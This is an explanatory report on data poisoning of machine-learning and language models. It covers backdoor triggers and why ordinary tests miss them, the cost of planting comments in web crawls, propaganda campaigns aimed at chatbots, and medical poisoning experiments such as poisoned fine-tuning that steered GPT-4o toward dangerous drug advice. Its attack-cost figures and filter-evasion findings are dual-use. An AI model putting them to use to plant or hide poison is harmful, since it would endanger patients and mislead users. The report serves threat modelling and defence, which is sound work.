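# Data poisoning of high-stakes AI systems: threat models, detection and repair

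## What data poisoning is and how a model learns it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The change takes effect when the developer trains the model on that data. A poisoned example is one training item, such as a document, an image or a patient record, that an attacker has planted or altered. The resulting model may perform worse on everything, get a few chosen cases wrong, or work well until a particular cue appears in its input.

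### How a model learns from data

A model consists of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training starts with weights that produce useless outputs and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the actual outputs and the desired ones. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It uses the gradient to move every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. The program performs these same calculations on any poisoned examples in the batch.

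In classification, the desired output is a label, such as "spam" or "tumour", that a person or some outside process attaches to each example. Language models need no such labelling because the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text itself. This helps attackers, because anyone who writes a web page writes both the inputs and the desired outputs for a model trained on it.

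Between input and output a neural network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, and the last of these usually determines the output through little more than a weighted sum. An encoder is a model, or part of one, that turns inputs into representations for other systems to reuse. A single image encoder might feed a diagnostic classifier, a search tool and a chatbot that reads scans, so damage to it travels. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks in which a compromised shared encoder produces attacker-chosen behaviour in the models built on it, with no change to the language model itself. (Representations also help the defence, since poisoned examples can stand out in them.)

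Developers train a large language model in stages, starting with pretraining, a long run on broad data, mostly from the web. Post-training then uses example conversations and human ratings of the model's answers to turn it into an assistant or agent. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists both stages as places where poison can enter. Some systems then go on to continual learning, in which one model trains on data that arrive in sequence, both before and after release.

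Attackers have poisoned deployed systems by exploiting continual learning, in which a system keeps updating on incoming data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, lists three real incidents of this kind. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of a ransomware family until it misclassified that family.

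### The three aims

The NIST taxonomy sorts poisoning by what the attacker wants.

Availability poisoning aims to make a model fail generally. In a 2008 attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and began blocking legitimate messages, which can lead users to turn it off.

Targeted poisoning is meant to make a model fail on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's photograph or one malicious file, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. A variant targets a subpopulation, such as every record that shares certain attributes. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

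Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misbehave only when the input contains a cue, called the trigger. It is the only poisoning aim that requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input, though the attacker does not always have to insert the trigger directly. Early triggers were a patch of pixels or an odd string, but *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) points to newer attacks on language models in which a subject or a scenario activates the behaviour. An ordinary user can then set off the backdoor by asking about that subject.

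Any of these aims is harder to reach when the attacker cannot choose the labels. Attacks under that restriction are called clean-label poisoning. The restriction applies in malware detection, where anybody can submit a file but antivirus engines label it. One approach is to alter an image slightly so that its representation in the model is close to that of the targeted input. The model then learns the correct label for the altered image and applies it to the target. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but a human reviewer who checks the labels will find nothing wrong with them.

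### From spam filters to the web

Data poisoning is older than deep learning. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In one test its precision, the share of flagged mail that really was spam, fell from 84% to 67%. Two years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and other researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST counts the worm study as the first known poisoning attack, although the spam work seems to have a claim to that title. In 2012 *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* stated the modern form of the concern, that an attacker usually cannot alter an existing training database but can often supply new data to it. In 2017 Gu and colleagues presented BadNets,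 the first backdoor created by poisoning. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels, and the classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. The main change since then is that developers now gather training text from across the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 planted documents to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

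### Where poisoning ends and prompt injection begins

A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting commands into text that the trained model will process. The attacker may be the user or a third party. When a third party hides the commands in a web page or email that the system reads, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

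A closely related attack targets retrieval-augmented generation systems, which look up documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. An attacker can change the answers by adding a false page to the document store. The literature often calls this "knowledge base poisoning", an unfortunate name, while Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection.

In practice, data poisoning is harder to clean up than prompt injection or false retrieved pages, which don't change the model's weights. Once an operator deletes an injected or false page, new conversations are free of it. Deleting a poisoned document after training doesn't remove its effect, which is already in the weights. If the developer later trains on chat logs or retrieved pages, any injected text in them becomes poisoned training data.

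### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy measures behaviour without the trigger, which for a classifier means the share of ordinary test inputs it gets right. Some language-model studies use the term more narrowly. In one set of experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues defined clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free outputs that did not switch. A high score on this measure is only weak evidence that the answers are good.

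The poisoning rate is the share of training data that is poisoned, and it can differ greatly depending on whether one counts documents or tokens. If a corpus has 99 clean documents of 100 tokens each and one poisoned document of 10,000 tokens, the poisoning rate is 1% by documents and about 50% by tokens.

### The mechanism in a small linear model

A toy spam filter shows how a backdoor gets into the weights. The filter describes each email by features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, such as the presence of certain words, and adds one more feature $t$, which is 1 if the email contains a rare string (the trigger) and 0 if it does not. It computes a score

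$$s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + w_t t$$

and converts the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the email is legitimate. The desired output $y$ is 1 for legitimate mail and 0 for spam. The attacker plants spam that contains the trigger and carries the label "legitimate".

With batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step changes the trigger's weight by

$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,t_i .$$

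Every clean email has $t_i = 0$, so its term is zero. Only poisoned examples change $w_t$, and each increases it by $(\eta/B)(1-p_i)$. In a single pass through the data, $N$ poisoned examples therefore increase $w_t$ by at most $N\eta/B$, regardless of the number of clean emails. A thousand times more clean data means about a thousand times more steps, but the extra steps don't change $w_t$.

Some numbers help. Take $\eta = 1$ and $B = 10$, and suppose the rest of the score for a typical spam email stays at −3, which gives it a 5% chance of passing as legitimate. About 40 poisoned examples raise the trigger's weight enough to bring that to 50%, and about 120 bring it to 88%. This holds whether the filter trains on ten thousand clean emails or ten billion. (Clean data do have an indirect effect. They set the score that the trigger has to overcome.)

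The result depends on assumptions that are easy to break. If each step averages over the whole dataset instead of a fixed-size batch, and the number of steps stays the same, the poisoned examples' push on the trigger's weight shrinks as clean data grow, so the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so steps without poisoned examples reduce the trigger's weight.

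The assumption that clean data contain nothing resembling the trigger matters most. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a model without it. The trigger is a shift of adjustable strength along one direction, clean examples also vary along that direction, and training reaches the optimum. Clean examples now counteract the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the data matters again. In a linear model, cutting that share a hundredfold means the trigger must be ten times stronger. If the model also has one nonlinear feature aligned with the trigger, the factor drops to about three. On images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned (about 0.5% of all training examples) and the same trigger strength, the attack success rate was 15% for the linear model and 97% for the one with the extra feature. The model is a single artificial neuron, and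 the main theorems fix its feature in the attacker's favour, so the exact factors should not be applied to real networks. But the results do suggest that estimates from linear models can underestimate the risk from poisoning.

Clean data counteract a trigger less when they vary less along its direction. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) both find that triggers work best in the directions where clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although their commentary states the reverse. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if it is extreme enough. They did not study whether a filter would detect such an example, and filters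 are designed to detect extreme outliers.

This is not a proof about large language models, because a deep network has no ready-made trigger feature and must first build one in its early layers. Experiments also differ from the toy filter in at least one way. In the sum above, there is no penalty for packing many poisoned examples into one batch, but Souly and colleagues found that attacks with densely packed batches needed more poisoned examples in total. They guess that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. The linear picture is best taken as a reason to expect that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share, which experiments must confirm.

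### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on test data that they kept out of training. This works fairly well against availability poisoning, since the damage shows up in the standard metrics. In the toy filter, though, a backdoor is stored in the weight $w_t$, which the filter multiplies by zero for any test email without the trigger, so the weight doesn't affect that email's score, however large it is.

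The poisoned emails also contain ordinary words, so they disturb the other weights a little, though theory suggests this disturbance can be tiny. Peinemann and colleagues show that a poisoned linear model gives the same outputs as a clean one on every clean input if clean data have no component along the poisoned example's direction. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean data do vary in that direction, and the change in clean accuracy scales with the square of the poisoned share, so it is very small when the share is small. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, clean accuracy even rose as the trigger got stronger, because strongly marked examples are easy to fit and interfere less with the rest.

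Test results can also be misleading because many developers make the test set by splitting off a random part of the data they collected. If that data was poisoned, so is the test set, and the backdoored model is marked correct on the triggered examples because its answers match the attacker's labels.

A tester is unlikely to hit the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and the attacker needs only one of them as a trigger.

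## Mapping who can put data into the system

Because ordinary tests rarely expose a backdoor, a defender should start earlier, with the people who are in a position to plant one. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system and what they could do to it. For data poisoning, writing one begins with a list of every route by which data reach the model. The usual routes are web crawls, hired contractors, partner institutions, feedback from users, and models that the developer downloads instead of training. (A downloaded model brings along whatever its own training data put into its weights.)

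The next step is to describe a plausible attacker for each route by their aim, access, knowledge and budget. The aim is general failure, failure on a few chosen inputs, or a backdoor. Access is whether the attacker can add or change inputs, labels or both, and whether they can do so once or repeatedly. For a backdoor, it also includes whether they can put the trigger in inputs the trained model later receives. Knowledge is what they can find out about the other data, the filters and the model. Budget is how many examples they can supply before they run out of money or time or raise suspicion.

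Take an invented case. Twenty hospitals share a diagnostic model, and each adds 5,000 scans a month, along with the diagnoses its radiologists made. The operator built the model on a downloaded image encoder, pays a contractor to label older scans, and collects corrections from the doctors who use it. A language model trained on web text writes up the findings. A first draft of the threat model might look like this:

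| Route | Attacker and aim | Access | Knowledge | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text behind the report writer | A state or an activist who wants to spread claims or damage models | Their own sites, and comments on other people's | Little, though some developers publish their filters | Many pages, few of which get through |
| Labelling contractor | A bribed worker who wants one diagnosis to fail | Labels only | The labelling instructions | The worker's daily quota |
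| Partner hospital | An insider who wants a backdoor or missed diagnoses | Scans and labels, every month | The file format and the local checks | At most 5,000 scans a month |
| Corrections from doctors | Anyone with a login who wants to shift answers on one kind of case | Labels on cases the model has already read | The model's answers | Whatever the login allows |
| Downloaded encoder | Its publisher, who wants a backdoor | Every weight in the encoder | Everything about the encoder, little about the hospitals | One upload |

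The insider is much better placed than the web author. They choose both the scan and the diagnosis, so they can use false labels, and they may later be able to add the trigger to a real patient's scan. The encoder's publisher has an advantage over even the insider, because filtering the hospitals' scans can't remove what is already in the encoder's weights. More people can attack through the web, since almost anyone can write there.

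Data can reach a model indirectly, so a list of routes is complete only when it traces each one back to the people who can write to it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for 34 European languages whose developers did no web crawling of their own and relied on datasets compiled by other organisations. Anyone who could get text into those datasets could get it into the model. In DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes often cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites. A developer who blocks those websites but trains on Wikipedia may still take in some of their claims. Besides publishing in volume, people can pay for edits to Wikipedia. beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for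 governments and billionaires* (2026) relays an investigation into paid edits that partners at the firm had ordered.

### From a web comment to a training set

Much of the web text used to train language models comes through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion a month and leaves out pages that require a login. An attacker doesn't need a website to put text into the archive, because many pages let strangers comment.

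*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. It assumes a weak attacker, an ordinary web user with software that posts comments automatically. This attacker can't see the developer's data or code and doesn't know which pages the crawler will collect, but can run the filtering tools that some developers publish. The attacker wants either to promote claims to the model's future users or to make the model worse.

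The estimate is a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the step before it:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

For the first, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard program that strips out menus and other clutter to leave plain text. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. The third comes from the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which makes 5.5% overall.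 So

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the finished corpus, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, must therefore try roughly 190,000 pages.

That figure overstates the work involved because it counts every page the attacker's software checks, including the 96.6% that have no comments and take almost no effort to skip. Dividing 250 by only the last two probabilities gives the number of comments actually posted, about 6,300.

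Other factors add to the attacker's work. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had a form that worked without an account. An attacker who uses only such pages still has to post about 6,300 comments, assuming those pages survive filtering as well as the rest, but must search some 820,000 pages to find enough places for them. Spam filters and moderators would stop an unknown share of the comments. Graf and colleagues could not measure that share because they posted only to test sites on their own machines, to avoid the risk of harming real sites and their readers. They also sampled pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate leaves out comments on pages that the next crawl skips. I would treat 6,300 as a minimum, except that the estimate depends on one developer's filters and a laxer pipeline would lower it.

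The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a short comment usually has little effect on whether its page passes. Page-quality filters are therefore not a defence against planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments as a separate source, which developers could remove or filter independently of the rest of the page.

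They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison flatters the attack, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl. Nor is a planted comment quite the same thing as one of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, each of which they built around the trigger. (In Graf and colleagues' own training runs, planted claims did shift the preferences of small models.)

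Advertising fails almost completely as a route for poisoned text, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of pages without asking their owners. Of more than a million advertising slots in the Common Crawl data, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl doesn't run them. Graf and colleagues then collected 10,000 pages again with a crawler that does run scripts. Three quarters of the slots now held adverts in sealed frames, whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. Another 5.6% held readable text, but it was all automatic suggestions from the advertising network or stray code. A threat model can give this route a low priority, at least for text.

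Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to four kinds of poison, using between 257 and 310 documents for each:

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
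| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company's product beats another's | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting thus removes odd strings but leaves most opinions in place. In the third row, 70% of the harmful answers survived even though the trigger usually vanished. The 250-document result concerns gibberish after a trigger, the kind of poison that rewriting removes best. If a developer rewrote every page and the survival rates multiplied, an attacker would need to try about 15 million pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting does not give that protection against someone who only wants to spread a claim. It may not protect against backdoors triggered by a subject either, since a faithful rewrite keeps the subject, but Graf and colleagues did not test those.

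### Campaigns on the open web

Several groups already publish text with AI systems in mind. The best known is the Pravda network, a set of websites that mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, based on work by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, which is one reason the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the articles were meant for language models, a practice it named "LLM grooming".

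NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims and found that they repeated them in about a third of answers. A later test, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly with a warning about the source. Results depend heavily on which questions testers ask. The later study favours another explanation, data voids. On some subjects hardly anyone except the propagandists has written anything, so a chatbot that looks for sources finds theirs.

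Plans from a second Russian operation leaked in 2026. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reviews 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. According to one planning document, the project for Germany had created 200,000 web pages and had a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Bloomberg, the reporters' news agency, used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files existed. It also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which were suspended by their hosting company in June 2026.

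These documents are good evidence of intent and of some publishing, but they don't measure any effect on a model. "Training" may only mean getting chatbots to find the pages when they search. The 200,000 pages are hardly comparable to the 190,000 attempts in Graf and colleagues' estimate, because comments are scattered over other people's websites, whereas a developer who identifies a propaganda site can block all its pages at once.

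Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, aims instead to damage machine intelligence, which its organisers regard as a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that they ask website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with subtle errors. One insider told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. Nobody outside the project knows how many sites take part or whether developers already filter the material out. Causing general damage is also hard, because correct code counteracts the bad code, and it probably takes far more poison than creating a backdoor.

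### Retrieval or training

A chatbot that repeats propaganda may have learned it in training or found it in a web search it just ran. Only the first is data poisoning. The time between a claim's publication and its repetition sometimes shows which happened. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because developers don't train and release a new model overnight.

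Most cases are less clear. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, September 2026) reported that four chatbots confirmed a debunked story about Armenia's prime minister in 11 of 24 answers. The test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

In the largest recent study, *LLM grooming, measured*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise as the election approached,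 and it was also high, at 20.9%, for answers in Russian about Sweden's election. The researchers conclude that most of the difference between languages comes from how the assistants choose sources during retrieval, rather than from a coordinated campaign.

Citations show what an assistant retrieved, so counting them was very unlikely to reveal an effect on the weights. But the study does weaken the common inference that a chatbot citing propaganda must have learned it in training.

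The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how strong the retrieval effect can be. The organization asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, although Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% of those and Mistral in 20%. Blocking 191 sites in Claude's searches reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference), possibly because other pages carried the same claims.

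The evidence that material has entered training data is strongest for ordinary state media, whose publishers may not have had AI in mind. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages matching articles scripted by the Chinese government or published in an official news app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the text in training. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher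 rates, as one would expect because larger models memorise more of all their training text.

To test the effect on a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and random Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The experiment shows that the added training caused the change, but 6,400 should not be read as a general threshold, because the articles were added together at the end of training, in a language where the model had little other training data.

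The covert campaigns have been traced less far. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda content in Common Crawl and signs that language models had taken it in. But a page in the archive still has to pass a developer's filters, and most pages don't. Some developers deliberately remove these sites. *TildeOpen LLM*'s developers blocked the Pravda network's domains and filtered Russian-language text on certain political topics more strictly, but have not tested how much difference this made. None of these studies shows that the Pravda network, the Social Design Agency or Poison Fountain has changed a released model's behaviour through its training. Testing this properly would require turning web search off and comparing models trained with and without the material, which outsiders can rarely do.

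Blocking a list of bad domains would miss most of the matching documents in Waight and colleagues' search. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread to other pages.

### The choice of denominator

State media make up a small part of the English web but a larger part of the web in some other languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, a large open training corpus, but state media from all countries supplied only 0.19% of its English pages in 2025. The share was 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Outlets under government editorial control can also gain share without any effort of their own. Their share of English state-media pages rose from about 60% to 93% between 2024 and 2025, mainly because independent broadcasters had begun to block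 crawlers.

Subject matters as much as language. The share that Waight and colleagues measured was 1.64% across all Chinese documents, but between 3% and 24% in documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions. The higher figures are more informative for someone who wants to know what a model will say about those leaders.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the hospital example. Suppose an insider at one of the 20 hospitals plants 250 scans in a single month. The operator can describe this in at least three ways. The last column of the table gives the chance that a reviewer's random sample of 100 scans from each pool will include at least one planted scan.

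| Pool | Scans | Poisoning rate (by scans) | Chance of drawing a planted scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital's monthly batch | 5,000 | 5% | 99% |
| All hospitals' scans that month | 100,000 | 0.25% | 22% |
| The full archive | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% |

The same 250 planted scans can be correctly reported as 0.025%, which an operator would prefer to quote to a regulator, or as 5%, which a critic would prefer. The rate that applies to training depends on how the operator updates the model. It is 0.25% if each update uses only the new month's scans, and 0.025% if the operator retrains on the whole archive. The 5% figure doesn't describe any training run of the shared model, but it is the most useful one for deciding where to look. A reviewer who samples each hospital separately will almost certainly draw a planted scan, though they still have to recognise it.

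All three rates may fail to capture the harm. Suppose the insider takes 250 scans that show an early lung tumour and labels them healthy, in a month when the 20 hospitals together contribute 1,000 such scans. A quarter of that month's early-tumour scans are then mislabelled, while the overall poisoning rate is still 0.25%.

The poisoning rate also depends on how long an attacker keeps contributing. A million-scan archive holds ten months of contributions, so an insider who plants 250 scans every month will have planted 2,500 by the end, or 0.25% of the archive, compared with 0.025% if they planted scans in only one month.

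## What a successful attack costs in medicine and other high-risk uses

The number of people a backdoor affects depends on how busy the model is, how often the trigger turns up, how reliably it works, and how long the operator takes to notice:

$$\text{people affected} = \text{cases per month} \times \text{share carrying the trigger} \times \text{attack success rate} \times \text{months until discovery}$$

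Suppose the 20 hospitals' shared model reads 60,000 cases a month (a case can include more than one scan). The trigger is in 0.5% of them, the attack success rate is 90%, and the operator finds out after six months. Then

$$60{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.9 \times 6 = 1{,}620,$$

or 270 people a month. Strictly, the last number should run until the hospitals stop using the model, which may be some time after they first suspect it.

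The time to discovery affects the six-month total much more than the attack success rate does. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, collect success rates between 60% and 95% from laboratory studies, and moving across that range changes the total only from 1,080 to 1,710. They estimate the time to discovery by expert judgment for several kinds of medical system, and the table applies some of their figures to the hospital example.

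| Time until discovery | Matching estimate from Abtahi and colleagues | People affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | None; faster than any of their scenarios | 270 |
| 6 months | Radiology model, lower end | 1,620 |
| 12 months | Radiology model, upper end | 3,240 |
| 24 months | Backdoored medical systems in general, upper end | 6,480 |
| 5 years | Organ allocation model, upper end | 16,200 |

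Not everyone in the last column is harmed. If the backdoor makes the model call scans healthy, it changes nothing for patients who are healthy. About 1% of the scans in the example show an early lung tumour. If the trigger is equally common among sick and healthy patients, about 16 of the 1,620 have a tumour that the model misses, and a radiologist may still catch some of those. But an insider who can add the trigger to chosen patients' scans could pick 1,620 patients who all have tumours. The estimate therefore also needs to include the share of affected people for whom the wrong answer matters. In this example, that share can change the result a hundredfold.

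The trigger could also be a naturally occurring feature, such as the image style of one make of scanner. If a tenth of cases have it, the six-month total rises to 32,400 people and about 324 missed tumours.

A common trigger should lead to faster discovery, though. Suppose someone traces one in 50 of the wrong answers back to the model, and the operator investigates after ten such reports. The backdoor then causes about 500 wrong answers before the investigation starts, however common the trigger is. Reaching 500 takes less than two months at 270 wrong answers a month, and more than 18 months at 27. Under these assumptions, a rarer trigger delays the investigation without increasing the number of victims. Slow diseases help the attacker because the reports start later. If a missed tumour takes a year to cause symptoms, a backdoor causing 270 wrong answers a month can affect 3,240 people before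 the first report arrives.

### Experiments on medical language models

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They trained their own models on altered copies of The Pile, a public collection of training text, rather than poisoning a released product. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which came up in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. At first they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the team had not attacked.

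The team then tried much smaller amounts. The main result, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The 4.8% is an increase over the unpoisoned model's rate, not the share of answers that were harmful. For the same poisoning rate, TechSpot reports a different measure, the share of answers containing incorrect information, which was over 7%.

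Measuring the poison as a share of the whole corpus makes the attack look smaller than it was. If 60 topics share 4.5% of the corpus, the average topic has 0.075%, so 0.001% of the whole corpus is about 1.3% of the text on one topic. (This is rough, since it mixes documents with tokens and some documents cover several topics.) Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They kept the poisoned share fixed as the corpus grew. Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but this may not apply to vaccine misinformation without a trigger, which has to compete with all the accurate text about vaccines in the corpus.

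On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones. The researchers also built a check that picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of the malicious content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research leader, Eric Oermann, works. The check needs no access to the training data or the weights, so it is practical for a hospital that buys its model.

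A hospital cannot judge from sensitivity alone whether doctors could tolerate the alarms. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful and the check wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (both numbers are invented). Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 92 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 84% of alarms would be false. Such a check is also likely to miss advice that is true in general but wrong for the particular patient.

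Clinical models often go through fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on real patient notes paired with either sound or harmful advice. The effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o was large:

| GPT-4o's advice on patient notes | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
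| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended a vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommended a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommended an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The poisoned models behaved similarly on a second set of patient summaries that they had not trained on. Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean models' scores on medical benchmarks as at the same level, which is a little generous. On PubMedQA, the model with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. But clean models fine-tuned for the other tasks scored as low as 61.6%, so a hospital without the clean counterpart for comparison would not have found the poisoned model's score unusual.

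This attack is easier to notice than a backdoor, because a tester who asked about vaccines for a dozen patients would probably spot it. It also needs a lot of poisoned data. The attack success rate rose with the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, and for CT scans and X-rays it stopped rising only when around 75% of the data was poisoned. An attacker who controls that much of the data is more like a dishonest supplier than a single careless or bribed employee.

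The breast cancer case study is smaller. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, used BioGPT, a biomedical model built on the old GPT-2 design, and fine-tuned one version on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They then trained it on poisoned questions and answers that promoted terms of their choice. One example was to suggest mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, in place of Tylenol for pain. (They call the promoted word a trigger, although it appears in the model's answer and not in the question.)

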